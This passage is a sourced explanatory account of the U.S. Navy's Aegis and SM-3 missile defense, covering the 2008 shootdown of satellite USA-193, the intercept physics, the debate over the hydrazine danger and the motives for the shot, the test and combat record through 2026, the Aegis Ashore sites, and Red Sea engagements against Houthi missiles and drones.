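On February 20, 2008, the cruiser Lake Erie, the ship from the Mountain Top trials, again launched a missile using data from distant sensors. The target in this operation, which the military named Burnt Frost, was an American spy satellite that had stopped working. The missile, an SM-3 that engineers had modified for this shot, struck the satellite 247 kilometers above the Pacific, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Succeeds In Intercepting Non-Functioning Satellite* (2008).

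The satellite, USA-193, belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office. Controllers lost contact with it soon after its launch in December 2006, so it still carried about 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) of hydrazine, a toxic fuel that had probably frozen. Atmospheric drag was lowering its orbit, and it would have fallen to Earth by early March 2008. The government said it wanted to break open the fuel tank before it reached the ground. Critics suspected that the interception was a test of an anti-satellite weapon.

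### How an SM-3 destroys its target

The SM-3 has three solid-fuel rocket stages. The first lifts it out of the launcher, the second carries it up through the atmosphere, and the third fires above nearly all the air. The ship steers the missile by radar commands, much as it steers an SM-2. The missile then drops its nose cone and releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that detects the target's heat with an infrared sensor. Fins don't work without air, so the kill vehicle steers with thrusters that push it sideways.

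It carries no explosive, because the collision supplies far more energy than an explosive could. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Gen. Cartwright from the Pentagon* (2008), General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the combined speed of the missile and satellite at roughly 22,000 miles per hour. That is about 9,800 meters per second, so each kilogram of the kill vehicle brings

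½ × *v*² = ½ × 9,800² ≈ 48 million joules

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, less than a tenth of the energy the collision releases per kilogram of kill vehicle. If the kill vehicle weighs 20 kilograms, the collision releases as much energy as about 230 kilograms of TNT.

The kill vehicle has to hit the satellite to damage it, whereas an SM-2 can miss an aircraft by a few meters and still destroy it with fragments.

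### A satellite compared with a ballistic missile

In some ways USA-193 was an easy target. It circled the Earth about 16 times a day on a path that sensors on the ground and in space had measured. The engineers could therefore choose where and when to meet it, whereas a ballistic missile may give a crew only minutes of warning. The satellite was also larger than a warhead, at about 4.6 by 2.4 meters, and had no decoys. Lake Erie's crew could practice by tracking the actual target. "By the time we did this, we had seen it a hundred times," the ship's weapons officer said in Garamone's *Lake Erie Crew Describes Satellite Shot*.

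The satellite's path would stay predictable only until it met thicker air. Cartwright explained that a warhead is shaped to fly through the atmosphere, but a satellite flips over and breaks apart. The Navy therefore had to hit it before it reached that air, but preferably not long before, because debris from a low intercept falls sooner.

Its speed made it a hard target. Suppose that the kill vehicle detects the satellite from 200 kilometers away and finds that it is on course to miss by one kilometer. To correct this with a steady sideways push, it needs an acceleration of

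*a* = 2 × *d* ÷ *t*²

where *d* is the expected miss and *t* is the time left. At 9,800 meters per second it has about 20 seconds and needs almost 5 meters per second squared. At half that closing speed, it would have twice as long and need only a quarter of the acceleration. The engineers could ease the problem by detecting the satellite from farther away or by aiming the missile more accurately beforehand. Antonelli, in *Dahlgren's Joint Government/National Laboratory/Industry Team Makes History in Satellite Shootdown*, lists both among the requirements.

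The satellite was also colder than a ballistic missile, which made it fainter to an infrared sensor. The total heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an object at 250 kelvins (−23°C) radiates about half as much as one at 300 kelvins (27°C). The planners chose the time of day and the missile's path partly to make the satellite look as bright as possible. Lake Erie fired at 5:26 p.m. Hawaiian time, when the satellite was in sunlight.

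### Six weeks of changes

Horn (2010), a briefing by the admiral who then ran the Aegis ballistic missile defense program, says the team had 45 days' notice. In that time the Applied Physics Laboratory built a computer model of the satellite from tracking data, and engineers simulated tens of thousands of engagements. Lockheed Martin rewrote hundreds of lines of Aegis code and tested the changes with sailors at the land site in New Jersey. Raytheon modified three SM-3s.

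Antonelli writes that the Aegis missile defense software has default settings that prevent it from engaging friendly tracks. USA-193 was an American satellite, so the engineers had to make sure the system would fire at it anyway.

They also needed SPY-1 to detect the satellite from farther away than in earlier missile tests. Cartwright and Antonelli describe new software, and Cartwright mentions extra test wiring, but neither mentions new radar hardware. Data from other sensors could have provided much of the extra range by narrowing the area the radar had to search. In the earlier estimate, one face searches about 2,300 directions. If it has to search only 23, it can spend 100 times as long on each, which in principle lets it detect the same object about three times as far away.

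The kill vehicle also needed a new aim point, because hitting the satellite in the wrong place might have left the tank intact. James Oberg, a space writer who defended the operation, reports in *Assessing the hazards of space hydrazine, and the media reportage of it* (The Space Review) that engineers programmed the vehicle to home in on the satellite's outline and then shift at the last moment toward the part in front of the tank.

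The Navy could not use the modified ship or missiles for anything else until technicians removed the changes. Two days after the shot, Lockheed Martin (2008) announced that its engineers would start restoring all three ships.

### From the President to the firing console

In December 2007, Scott Large, head of the National Reconnaissance Office, raised the problem with General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command. Chilton's staff studied it over the Christmas holidays and briefed the National Security Council. Chilton told Oberg that the missile defense staff had argued against the mission as a distraction from their own work. He also recalled warning President Bush that people would call it an anti-satellite test, and Bush answering, "I don't care what people will say."

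The remaining steps took six weeks, and nearly all of that time went into deciding and preparing. The times here are US Eastern.

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January 8 | Officials brief Bush on the risk and the options |
| February 14 | The government announces the plan, and Lake Erie leaves port |
| February 20, morning | The space shuttle Atlantis lands, out of reach of any debris |
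| About 1 p.m. | Defense Secretary Robert Gates approves the shot |
| 10:26:09 p.m. | The satellite rises above Lake Erie's horizon |
| 10:26:47 p.m. | Lake Erie launches one SM-3 |
| About 10:29:35 p.m. | The kill vehicle hits the satellite |
| 10:50 p.m. | A space operations center in California confirms the breakup |

Gates acted on Chilton's recommendation after consulting the White House, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *One-Time Mission*. Strategic Command ran the intercept. The destroyer Decatur was at sea as a backup to the firing ship, and the destroyer Russell waited in Pearl Harbor to replace either one.

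Aboard Lake Erie, the computers had been continuously calculating a firing solution from other sensors' data. Civilian experts had helped the crew prepare, but sailors ran the consoles. According to a U.S. Department of Defense photograph caption (2008), Petty Officer Andrew Jackson activated the missile from the combat information center. The launch was therefore not in Auto-Special, though neither Antonelli nor the captain names an engagement mode.

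After launch, SPY-1 picked up the missile and searched the part of the sky where the satellite should appear. When it found the satellite, the computers calculated a new solution from the ship's own track and sent the missile steering commands. This was launch on remote, as described earlier for shared radar data. The kill vehicle then finished the engagement with its own sensor. It and the satellite closed almost ten kilometers in the last second before the collision, too fast for anyone on the ship to help it choose where to hit.

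CelesTrak's *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis* (2008) gives the exact launch time and the moment the satellite rose above the horizon, and cites a newspaper report that the missile flew for about 170 seconds. Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, later wrote that the flight took four minutes. The shorter time is more likely, because after four minutes the satellite would already have passed the ship, and the missile would have been chasing it instead of meeting it nearly head-on.

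The satellite was above the horizon for about three and a half minutes before the hit. On the Vincennes, Rogers had about as long to decide what the approaching aircraft was. The Lake Erie's crew didn't have to identify their target, because officials had done so weeks earlier. The automated system could still have missed, but there was almost no chance of it engaging the wrong target.

### Would the fuel tank have reached the ground?

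The tank was a titanium sphere about a meter across. In Garamone's *Navy to Shoot Down Malfunctioning Satellite* (2008), Cartwright said the hydrazine would spread over an area about the size of two football fields and could kill someone who stayed close and inhaled a lot of it.

The head of the Missile Defense Agency later put the chance of a human casualty at between 1 in 45 and 1 in 25, more than 200 times the accepted limit of 1 in 10,000 for a falling satellite. Critics gave lower estimates. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited a rough calculation of 2 in 1,000, and *4 Questions from Geoff Forden* (Forden, 2008) put the chance at 3.5 percent at most. Even 2 in 1,000 is 20 times the limit, so the official case depends less on these numbers than on whether the tank would have survived the fall, which all of them assume.

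A NASA study concluded that the satellite's hydrazine tank would survive reentry. It assumed that the hydrazine started at 214 kelvins (−59°C) and found that the fuel would absorb 29.34 million joules on the way down, 68 percent of what it needed to reach its melting point. Yousaf Butt, an astrophysicist, obtained the study through a freedom of information request and criticized it in *On the technical study of USA 193's fuel tank reentry*, published in The Space Review. Butt thought a starting temperature of about 260 kelvins was more realistic, and according to the study itself, the real temperature was probably higher than 214 kelvins.

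This objection matters less than it seems. By the study's figures, warming the hydrazine from 260 kelvins to its melting point takes 10.6 million joules, which leaves 18.7 million for melting. Melting a kilogram takes about 0.4 million joules, so only about 47 of the 454 kilograms would melt.

Butt's other objection is more serious. The study assumed the frozen fuel was spread evenly around the inside of the tank, where it would absorb heat from the whole wall. But the tank was only 76 percent full, so part of the wall had no fuel behind it. Butt calculated that the air would burn through this part at an altitude of about 48 kilometers, and that air pressure would then break the tank open at about 33 kilometers, high enough for the hydrazine to disperse harmlessly.

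Johnson replied to such criticism that outsiders lacked the expertise for the calculation, which is a weak answer to a specific objection. He had better evidence in the titanium tanks recovered after other spacecraft fell, but those had been empty or nearly empty when they began their descent. The public evidence shows that the tank might have survived, but it doesn't support the confidence officials expressed that it would.

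### Safety measure or weapon test

The suspicion about motives came mainly from the timing. In January 2007 China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, and the United States was among the countries that criticized the test. Forden, a weapons analyst, also pointed to the reported cost of up to $60 million and guessed that $40 million of it was for collecting data, much of which could help improve the interceptor. China and Russia criticized the American shot.

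Johnson's account, which Day discusses in *Burning Frost, the view from the ground*, defends the official reason most fully. Early in 2007, Johnson had warned about the danger of the satellite's fall, and that spring NASA gave the satellite's owners software to study it. He wrote that in many classified meetings he never heard any reason for the shot except protecting people. He also argued that the United States did not need to prove it could shoot down a satellite, because it had already done so from a fighter in 1985.

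Johnson's evidence makes it hard to believe that the hydrazine was a last-minute cover story. But he worked on debris and casualty risks and took no part in the diplomatic discussions. Day points out that the United States had retired the 1985 weapon long before, so Burnt Frost did reveal an ability the country had not publicly possessed. Day suspects that some official listed this as an advantage as well as a drawback. That is plausible, and Bush could still have approved the shot for safety reasons.

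Whatever the motive, engineers had turned a missile defense ship into an anti-satellite weapon in about six weeks, and they could have done it again. According to Day, however, the SM-3 of that time could not go much higher than it did against USA-193, and most satellites orbit well above 250 kilometers. The Chinese target had been at about 860 kilometers.

### The debris

The day after the shot, Cartwright said that sensors had found no piece larger than a football. On February 25 the Pentagon announced it was confident the missile had destroyed the tank, according to American Forces Press Service's *Officials Declare Satellite Mission Successful* (2008).

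NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2008) reports that most of the debris fell within an hour. Two days after the shot, 360 pieces at least 5 centimeters across were still in orbit. The collision had thrown some of them much higher, and CelesTrak found one whose orbit reached 2,689 kilometers. To reach that height, a fragment needed to gain only about 0.6 kilometers per second on top of the satellite's 7.8. But each orbit brought the fragments back down to about the height of the collision, 250 kilometers, where there is enough air to slow them a little on every pass, so even the high orbits soon shrank.

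The debris fell more slowly than officials had predicted. The Pentagon had expected it to be gone in 40 days. In a paper quoted by The Space Review, NASA had told the United Nations that more than 99 percent of what remained in orbit would fall within a week. On May 12, after 81 days, 12 of the 360 known pieces, or 3 percent, were still in orbit, according to Solar Daily, so NASA's forecast was also wrong if it was counting pieces of that size. The last tracked piece came down by October 2009, 20 months after the shot, according to a Secure World Foundation report cited in SpacePolicyOnline's *Soviet Space, Orbital Debris Expert Nick Johnson Passes Away*.

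While the debris was in orbit, some pieces passed within five kilometers of working satellites and of the International Space Station. The National Reconnaissance Office postponed the launch of a new satellite to avoid them, according to *USA 193 debris* (2008). The Chinese test left a far longer-lasting hazard. By the end of March 2008, American sensors had identified about 2,700 large fragments from it, and Cartwright expected debris in those orbits to stay up for 20 to 40 years.

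## Ballistic missile defense at sea and at Aegis Ashore

The SM-3 is designed to destroy ballistic missiles, which burn their engines early in flight and then coast to their targets, often through space. The United States has tested the SM-3 against such missiles since 2002 and first fired it in combat in April 2024. In December 2023, 49 American Aegis ships could defend against ballistic missiles, and the Missile Defense Agency expected 56 by late 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

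### Minutes instead of seconds

A ballistic missile gives its target more warning than a sea-skimmer does. If it flies a distance *R* using as little energy as possible, then roughly

flight time = √(2*R* ÷ *g*)

greatest height = *R* ÷ 4

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. (This ignores the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns.) A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers takes seven and a half minutes and climbs to 250 kilometers. The slower sea-skimmer in the earlier examples reaches the ship 84 seconds after it crosses the horizon.

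The path is also easier to predict, because only gravity acts on the missile once its engine stops and it has left the atmosphere. But small measurement errors grow over time. If the radar's speed measurement is off by 10 meters per second, the predicted position is off by 3 kilometers after five minutes, and the interceptor's kill vehicle has to correct for that error.

The SM-3 works only above the atmosphere. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers spends almost six minutes above 100 kilometers, where space is usually said to begin. A missile with a range of 300 kilometers peaks at about 75 kilometers, so the ship has to wait and use an SM-6 against it as it comes down.

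### A small patrol box

Minutes of warning help only if the ship is in the right place. Suppose the 1,000-kilometer missile is heading for a city, the ship is level with a point 200 kilometers short of the city, and the SM-3 averages an assumed 3 kilometers per second. The last chance to hit the missile above 100 kilometers comes 400 seconds after its launch, and the crew has a firing solution after 150 seconds. That leaves the SM-3 at most 250 seconds to reach the missile, enough to travel 750 kilometers.

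| Ship's distance to the side of the missile's path | SM-3's flight time to the last possible intercept | Time the crew has left to fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 kilometers | 45 seconds | 205 seconds |
| 400 kilometers | 140 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 700 kilometers | 240 seconds | 10 seconds |

A ship protecting a city has to stay in a small area. "You have to be in a tiny little box," Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, complained in 2018. He had six ships on such patrols, and another 18 were at various stages of preparing to relieve them. Basing ships closer to their patrol areas reduces the number needed. Navy officials said that four destroyers at Rota, in Spain, could do the work of about ten based on the American east coast.

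### Competition for the radar

Searching for ballistic missiles takes radar time away from the search for aircraft and sea-skimmers. SPY-1 has to spend 16 times as long on each direction to detect the same object twice as far away, by the fourth-power rule given earlier. Watching 100 directions toward a launch area for 16 milliseconds each would take 1.6 seconds. That would lengthen one face's ordinary search from 2.3 seconds to 3.9, and a fast sea-skimmer would come 1.4 kilometers closer in the extra time.

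Before Baseline 9, ships couldn't perform ballistic missile defense and air defense at the same time, because they processed the signals for missile defense in separate equipment. Morton writes in *The Aegis Warship* (2016) that this limited air defense "to an unknown extent". Baseline 9 combined the two processors and let the radar form two beams at a time. In an October 2023 test, a destroyer intercepted two short-range ballistic missiles while also engaging two drones that imitated cruise missiles.

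### Who decides to fire

The computers track the missile, predict where it will land and calculate when an SM-3 could intercept it. In the SM-3 test that Landis described, the system then prompted an operator to launch. A sailor also activated the missile that hit the satellite. The Navy does not publish which engagement modes its crews may use with the SM-3.

The longer warning makes Auto-Special less necessary. A crew that takes 45 seconds in manual mode could fire in time from the first two positions in the table. A large raid could still overwhelm that crew, because missiles that arrive in groups leave much less time for each decision. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war.

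A captain always has the authority to defend the ship. When the target is a city or an air base, the authority to engage normally comes from the regional air defense commander, who can delegate it to the ship. That commander can see which other ships and land batteries can intercept a missile, and so can avoid wasting several interceptors on one missile while another gets through. NATO commands and controls the Aegis Ashore site in Poland when the site is defending the alliance's European members.

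### The test record

The Congressional Research Service lists 49 SM-3 intercept attempts with known outcomes from January 2002 to February 2024, counting the two ballistic targets of October 2023 as one. Forty (82 percent) succeeded. The success rate was almost the same against targets of medium or longer range (13 of 16) as against the others (27 of 33).

Hardware caused several of the failures. The kill vehicle's steering thrusters malfunctioned in 2003, and the interceptor's third-stage motor failed in 2011 and again in 2018. Human error was responsible for at least two others. In December 2006, an incorrect setting aboard the cruiser Lake Erie kept the first of two SM-3s from launching, and the crew held back the second because the test required both. In June 2017, according to press reports, a sailor mistakenly labeled the target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself in flight.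 The crew of the Vincennes had made the opposite mistake, and in both cases the computers worked correctly but had been given the wrong label.

The cause matters because a ship can fire twice at the same missile. If each SM-3 has an 82 percent chance of hitting, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − 0.82)² = 0.97

A broken motor in one interceptor doesn't affect the other, but a wrong setting or a target mislabeled as friendly can stop both. The chance that at least one interceptor hits is therefore lower than it would be if their failures were independent.

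Aegis ships have also intercepted ballistic missiles inside the atmosphere, using a modified SM-2 and later the SM-6. The same list includes 11 of these tests, with one clear failure in May 2021. In another test two months later, the agency could confirm only one of two intercepts. Three of the successes, in 2017, 2023 and 2024, were against medium-range missiles.

Hypersonic glide weapons maneuver unpredictably inside the upper atmosphere, where the SM-3 can't follow them. The Missile Defense Agency said in 2023 that the SM-6 was the only interceptor available against them and had limited capability. In March 2025 the destroyer Pinckney tracked a maneuvering hypersonic target and fired a simulated SM-6 at it. A separate interceptor for the glide phase is due in 2034.

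### Remote data and the 2020 test

A ship that relies on its own radar may detect an incoming missile too late to use the SM-3's full range. In February 2013, Lake Erie used satellite data to fire at a medium-range target before its own radar had found it. In December 2018, the land test site in Hawaii carried out an engage-on-remote intercept, in which outside sensors supported the shot throughout. The Missile Defense Agency's director, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, told Congress that this method let a ship defend seven times as much area as it could alone. Allies can also supply the data, as in a 2021 exercise when an American destroyer calculated its firing solution from a Dutch frigate's radar track.

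The most demanding use of remote data came on November 16, 2020, when the destroyer John Finn intercepted a target representing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Congress had ordered the test. The Army launched the target from Kwajalein Atoll, and satellites and other sensors tracked it. A command center in Colorado combined their data and sent the result to the ship, which was hundreds of miles east of Hawaii and had no direct access to the sensors' data.

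John Finn's crew moved the ship to improve the odds and fired an SM-3 Block IIA, a larger and faster version that the United States developed with Japan. The prediction was poor because sensors covered so little of the Pacific. Hill said the uncertainty grew larger than in any earlier test and the kill vehicle made its largest correction ever to hit the target.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, noted that the target was simple, the conditions were "highly favorable" and the test was not an operational one. It also pointed out that parts taken from the Block IIA had contributed to the shortcomings of another kill vehicle, meant for defense against ICBMs, which the Pentagon had cancelled. Hill agreed that the test showed only that such an intercept was feasible and promised a harder target within a couple of years. The Congressional Research Service's list, updated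 in March 2025, has no second test of this kind.

In May 2021 the Pentagon nevertheless moved 11 of the interceptors from development to possible use on ships. This was reasonable for an emergency but weak grounds for relying on them to protect the United States, because one success against one simple target is little evidence of how often later shots would work.

### Decoys and scripted tests

In 2010 the physicists George Lewis and Theodore Postol examined ten tests that the agency had counted as successes. They argued that in eight or nine of them the interceptor had hit the body of the missile and missed the warhead, which could have continued toward the ground and exploded. The agency replied that they had left out the tests in which the warhead separated from the missile, and that its interceptors were striking within inches of the intended point.

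The test list supports the first part of this reply. By the end of 2009, the SM-3 had succeeded against five of six separating targets, which required the kill vehicle to hit the warhead itself. The criticism still applies to targets that stay in one piece, because breaking up such a missile might save the city it was aimed at but drop a working warhead on another.

Decoys are a harder problem for the agency. A light balloon and a heavy warhead released at the same speed follow the same path through space, because there is no air to slow the balloon. If a missile releases nine decoys that the defenders can't tell from the warhead, a single SM-3 with an 82 percent chance of hitting what it aims at has only an 8 percent chance of destroying the warhead. Firing at all ten objects takes at least ten interceptors.

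The SM-3 has some means of telling warheads from decoy balloons. The Block IB's sensor measures infrared light in two bands, and comparing the two gives an estimate of an object's temperature that does not depend on its size. This lets it distinguish a warm warhead from a cold balloon. Critics argue that an enemy could heat the balloons or hide the warhead inside one.

DOT&E reported in January 2024 that the system had intercepted missiles with "complex-separating" warheads, but that tests and computer models had not covered all the expected missile types, missile features or raid sizes. No test on the public list involved more than two ballistic missiles at once. The agency defends its step-by-step approach with Meyer's motto, "build a little, test a little, learn a lot." That is a good way to develop a missile, but a country deciding how much to rely on the system also needs to know how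 well it performs against a raid.

### Romania and Poland

Putting the system on land frees ships from having to stay in assigned patrol areas. In 2009, the Obama administration announced a plan to defend Europe against missiles from countries such as Iran, first with ships and later with two land sites called Aegis Ashore. Each site has a launcher with 24 SM-3s and a building like the upper part of an Aegis ship, which holds the radar and computers.

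The Romanian site became operational in May 2016. Construction in Poland began that month and was supposed to finish in 2018, but the contractor fell years behind. NATO declared the Polish site ready in July 2024.

The Navy runs both sites but would prefer to give them up. In 2021 Admiral Michael Gilday, Richardson's successor, listed Aegis Ashore among the duties the Navy should shed so that its sailors could go to sea. The Army was the obvious candidate to take over the sites, but it had no experience with Aegis and had not agreed.

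### Japan and Guam

Japan planned two Aegis Ashore sites and cancelled them in June 2020. The interceptor drops its first-stage booster soon after launch, and the government had assured people living near one proposed site that the booster would fall on a military training area or in the sea. It then learned that keeping this promise would require changing the missile as well as the software, which would be expensive and take many years. Residents near the other site had also objected. Japan chose to put the equipment on two new ships, due in 2028 and 2029. Its eight existing missile defense destroyers are then to return to air defense.

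Hill said the hilly terrain of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, would limit what a single site could detect, so the agency spread the radars and launchers across the island and connected them. The plan combines Aegis fire control and Standard Missiles with the Army's Patriot and THAAD, another ballistic missile defense system. Aegis handles ballistic and hypersonic threats, and the Army's systems handle cruise missiles.

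The Missile Defense Agency made its first intercept from Guam on December 10, 2024. An aircraft released a medium-range ballistic target over the ocean, the new AN/TPY-6 radar tracked it, and Aegis destroyed it with an SM-3 Block IIA. The test showed that the radar, the Aegis computers and a launcher on land worked together. In a war with China, Guam would also need them to work with the Army's systems against several kinds of missile, which the test did not cover.

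### Russia's objections

One of Russia's two objections to the European sites concerned the launcher, which the United States adapted from the vertical cells on its ships. Those cells also hold Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said that the sites therefore violated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-based launchers for missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

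The United States replied that the land version lacked the software, fire control equipment and other hardware needed to launch a Tomahawk, and that its agreements with Romania and Poland allowed only defensive interceptors. But in August 2019, less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the American military fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. The Pentagon said this was not the Aegis Ashore system. The test made Russia's concern about converting the European sites more plausible, though it did not prove that they could fire Tomahawks. In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in exchange for similar access to two Russian bases.

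The second objection was that the interceptors could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. American officials answered that the sites were in the wrong place to intercept Russian missiles flying north toward the United States and had too few interceptors. The two sites hold 48 SM-3s, while Russia has more than a thousand warheads on long-range missiles. The small number of interceptors is enough to make this answer convincing for the sites as they are.

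Russia was more concerned about later developments and wanted a binding legal guarantee, which the United States refused to give. The United States did cancel the Block IIB, a planned faster version that had worried Russia most, but the 2020 test showed that the existing Block IIA could hit an ICBM-range target in some conditions. American officials can still point to the small number of interceptors, but they can no longer argue that the missile is incapable of intercepting an ICBM.

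### The SM-3 in combat

The Navy first used SM-3s in combat during Iran's attack on Israel on April 13 and 14, 2024, when the destroyers Arleigh Burke and Carney fired from the eastern Mediterranean. It has since used far more. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* and *Last Rounds?* provide the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) reports CSIS's estimate for 2026.

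| Fighting | SM-3s fired |
| --- | --- |
| Iran's attack on Israel, April 2024 | 4 to 7 |
| Iran's second attack on Israel, October 2024 | 12 |
| War between Israel and Iran, June 2025 | About 80 |
| First 39 days of the American war with Iran, 2026 | 130 to 250 |

In 12 days in June 2025, the Navy fired more SM-3s than it had in two decades of tests. Those firings should have produced far better evidence of how well the missile works, but the Navy has not published a hit rate. After the April 2024 attack, US Central Command said that American forces had destroyed at least six ballistic missiles. That count included one still on its launcher in Yemen and did not separate the SM-3's hits from those of other weapons. In June 2025, Israeli interceptors and more than 150 American THAAD interceptors engaged the same stream of about 550 missiles, so even the military may find it hard to tell which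 interceptor made each hit.

Claims about whether an interceptor hit its target can be uncertain. In March 2026 Iran fired two missiles at the American and British base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, about 4,000 kilometers away. One failed in flight, and an American warship fired an SM-3 at the other. The Washington Examiner's *Iran launches two missiles at Diego Garcia* (2026) reported that nobody knew whether the interceptor had hit. The Maritime Executive's *Iranians Feint Attack on Diego Garcia* (2026) cited American sources who said it had.

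Holliday and Dowell (2026), in *Iran Targeted Diego Garcia Base with Ballistic Missiles*, say only that the second missile failed to reach its target after the ship fired. That is the safest description. Iran had said its missiles could fly no more than 2,000 kilometers, and an analyst quoted in RUSI's *The United Kingdom* (2026) suggested that Iran had improvised these missiles from a space launcher. Such a missile might well have failed even if the ship had not fired.

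### Cost and stocks

CSIS estimates that the Navy had 410 SM-3s before the 2026 war. If the Navy fired 130 to 250, it had 160 to 280 left. At the most recent unit cost of $28.7 million, replacing the missiles fired would cost $3.7 billion to $7.2 billion.

The starting figure may be too high. CSIS calculated it from budget documents, assuming that a missile lasts 20 years. But auditors reported in 2023 that the Navy could safely keep the Block IB for 12 years and the older Block IA for 18. Unless the Navy has extended those limits, some of the missiles in the estimate were already too old to use.

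Ships can't reload SM-3s at sea. A destroyer that has used up its interceptors has to return to port, so a region can run short while the Navy still has plenty elsewhere.

The Navy was due to receive 66 SM-3s in 2026. At that rate, replacing those fired in the war would take two to almost four years. Newly ordered missiles take about five and a half years to arrive, according to Small Wars Journal, so deliveries over the next few years depend mostly on orders already placed.

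In two successive budgets, the Pentagon proposed to stop buying the SM-3 Block IB and buy only 12 a year of the more expensive Block IIA. Congress added money to keep the Block IB in production. CSIS reports that the Block IB's price rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million in three budget years, and attributes this partly to uncertainty over future orders.

In October 2026 the Pentagon signed a $6.3 billion deal with Raytheon, which makes the SM-3, to replenish US interceptors, according to *Pentagon, Raytheon sign $6.3B deal to replenish US missile interceptor supply* (Fletcher, 2026). A month later, while President Trump was considering whether to resume the war with Iran, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few types of American munitions as critically short.

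## Destroyers against Houthi missiles and drones, 2023 to 2025

From October 2023 to January 2025, Aegis destroyers in and around the Red Sea shot down antiship missiles and drones, sometimes almost daily. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls about a third of Yemen, launched them from the shore. They said they were supporting the Palestinians during the war in Gaza, but they fired at ships tied to dozens of nations, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. They hit no American warships in those fifteen months. One of the destroyers, Mason, had also come under Houthi fire before October 2023.

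### USS Mason in 2016

One night in October 2016, Mason's tactical action officer called "Vampire, Vampire, Vampire" over the ship's internal network to warn of an incoming missile. A lieutenant who was on the bridge recalls this in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Reality Strikes, Readiness Prevails*. The crew fired at suspected missiles on three days that month.

| Date | What the crew detected | What happened |
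| --- | --- | --- |
| October 9 | Two cruise missiles from a site about 30 miles away | Mason fired two SM-2s and an Evolved Sea Sparrow. One missile fell into the sea by itself, and an SM-2 may have hit the other. |
| October 12 | One cruise missile | Mason destroyed it about 8 miles away, and the crew saw an explosion. |
| October 15 | A "possible inbound missile" | Mason fired interceptors. The Pentagon could not confirm that there had been a missile. |

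Details of the first two days come from CSIS's *USS Mason Launches Three Interceptors to Defend Against Yemen Cruise Missile Attack* and Stars and Stripes' *Aegis defense system helped stop missile attack on USS Mason*. After several days of checking other ships' radars, aircraft and satellite images, the Navy believed the third might have been a false alarm, according to Military Times' *False alarm may have triggered U.S. Navy warship's missile defense system* (2016).

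In a later, more favorable account, *USS Carney's Success Showed Value of Aegis, SM-2, VLS, Alert Crew*, Burgess writes that SM-2s brought down at least five of seven missiles fired at Mason. The first two attacks account for only three missiles, so the other four would have to come from the day on which the Pentagon could not confirm any. One intercept is well supported and a second is possible.

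A Pentagon spokesman still called the captain's decision on October 15 appropriate. An official told Stars and Stripes that a crew has about 90 seconds to identify a missile and respond, and nobody could have ruled out a false track in that time. If there were no missiles, the mistake wasted only a few interceptors, but it could have done far more harm with an airliner nearby.

### USS Carney, October 19, 2023

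The destroyer Carney, which entered service in 1996, was in the northern Red Sea twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel. At about 4 p.m., sailors heard an announcement to clear the weather decks, the open parts of the ship where a missile launch could injure them. A radar technician in the sleeping quarters then heard the ship launching missiles and firing its 5-inch gun. The technician knew that no live-fire drill was scheduled.

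Over ten hours, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles, according to the U.S. Navy. The Pentagon's count that day was three missiles and about eight drones. Officials raised it the next day to four missiles and 14 drones, Good Morning America reported. The first count was about eight short of the final 19, so when the only figure for an engagement was announced within hours, it may also be too low.

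*US Navy destroyer in Red Sea shoots down cruise missiles* (Martinez, 2023) reported that the Pentagon thought the missiles were heading for Israel and had preliminarily assessed that Carney was not the target. This changes how long the crew has to respond. By the horizon formula given earlier, the ship's radar could detect a cruise missile flying 50 meters above the sea at 45 kilometers. At 250 meters per second, on a path passing 20 kilometers from the ship, the missile would stay in view for more than five minutes. A crew in manual mode would have time to engage it, although the shot becomes harder once the missile has passed the ship.

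The average pace was also slow, about one target every half hour, though some targets probably arrived in groups. The Navy has not published the warning time for any of them.

Carney used SM-2s and its gun, but the Navy has not said how many rounds of each. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Defense News that ships at first threw the "kitchen sink" at incoming weapons (*How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack a year ago changed the Navy*, 2024). The Navy released a photograph of Carney's combat information center during the fight with the screens blotted out.

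USS Carney went home in May 2024. The U.S. Navy credits it with 51 engagements, while Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, reported 55 engagements and 71 missiles fired (McLane (2025), in *Status of the Force Address as delivered*). The two counts may include different things. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, lists 51 engagements of Houthi weapons, two strikes on Yemen and one Iranian ballistic missile, for a total of 54. The 71 missiles may also include some that Carney fired at targets on land, so dividing 71 by 55 would not reliably give the number of interceptors fired per target.

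### The mass attack of January 9, 2024

At about 9:15 p.m. on January 9, the Houthis launched drones and missiles toward shipping lanes where dozens of merchant ships were passing. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, said that the American destroyers Gravely, Laboon and Mason, the British destroyer Diamond, and F/A-18 fighters from the carrier Eisenhower shot down 18 attack drones, two antiship cruise missiles and one antiship ballistic missile. The Aviationist (2024) reported that Britain considered it the largest attack so far.

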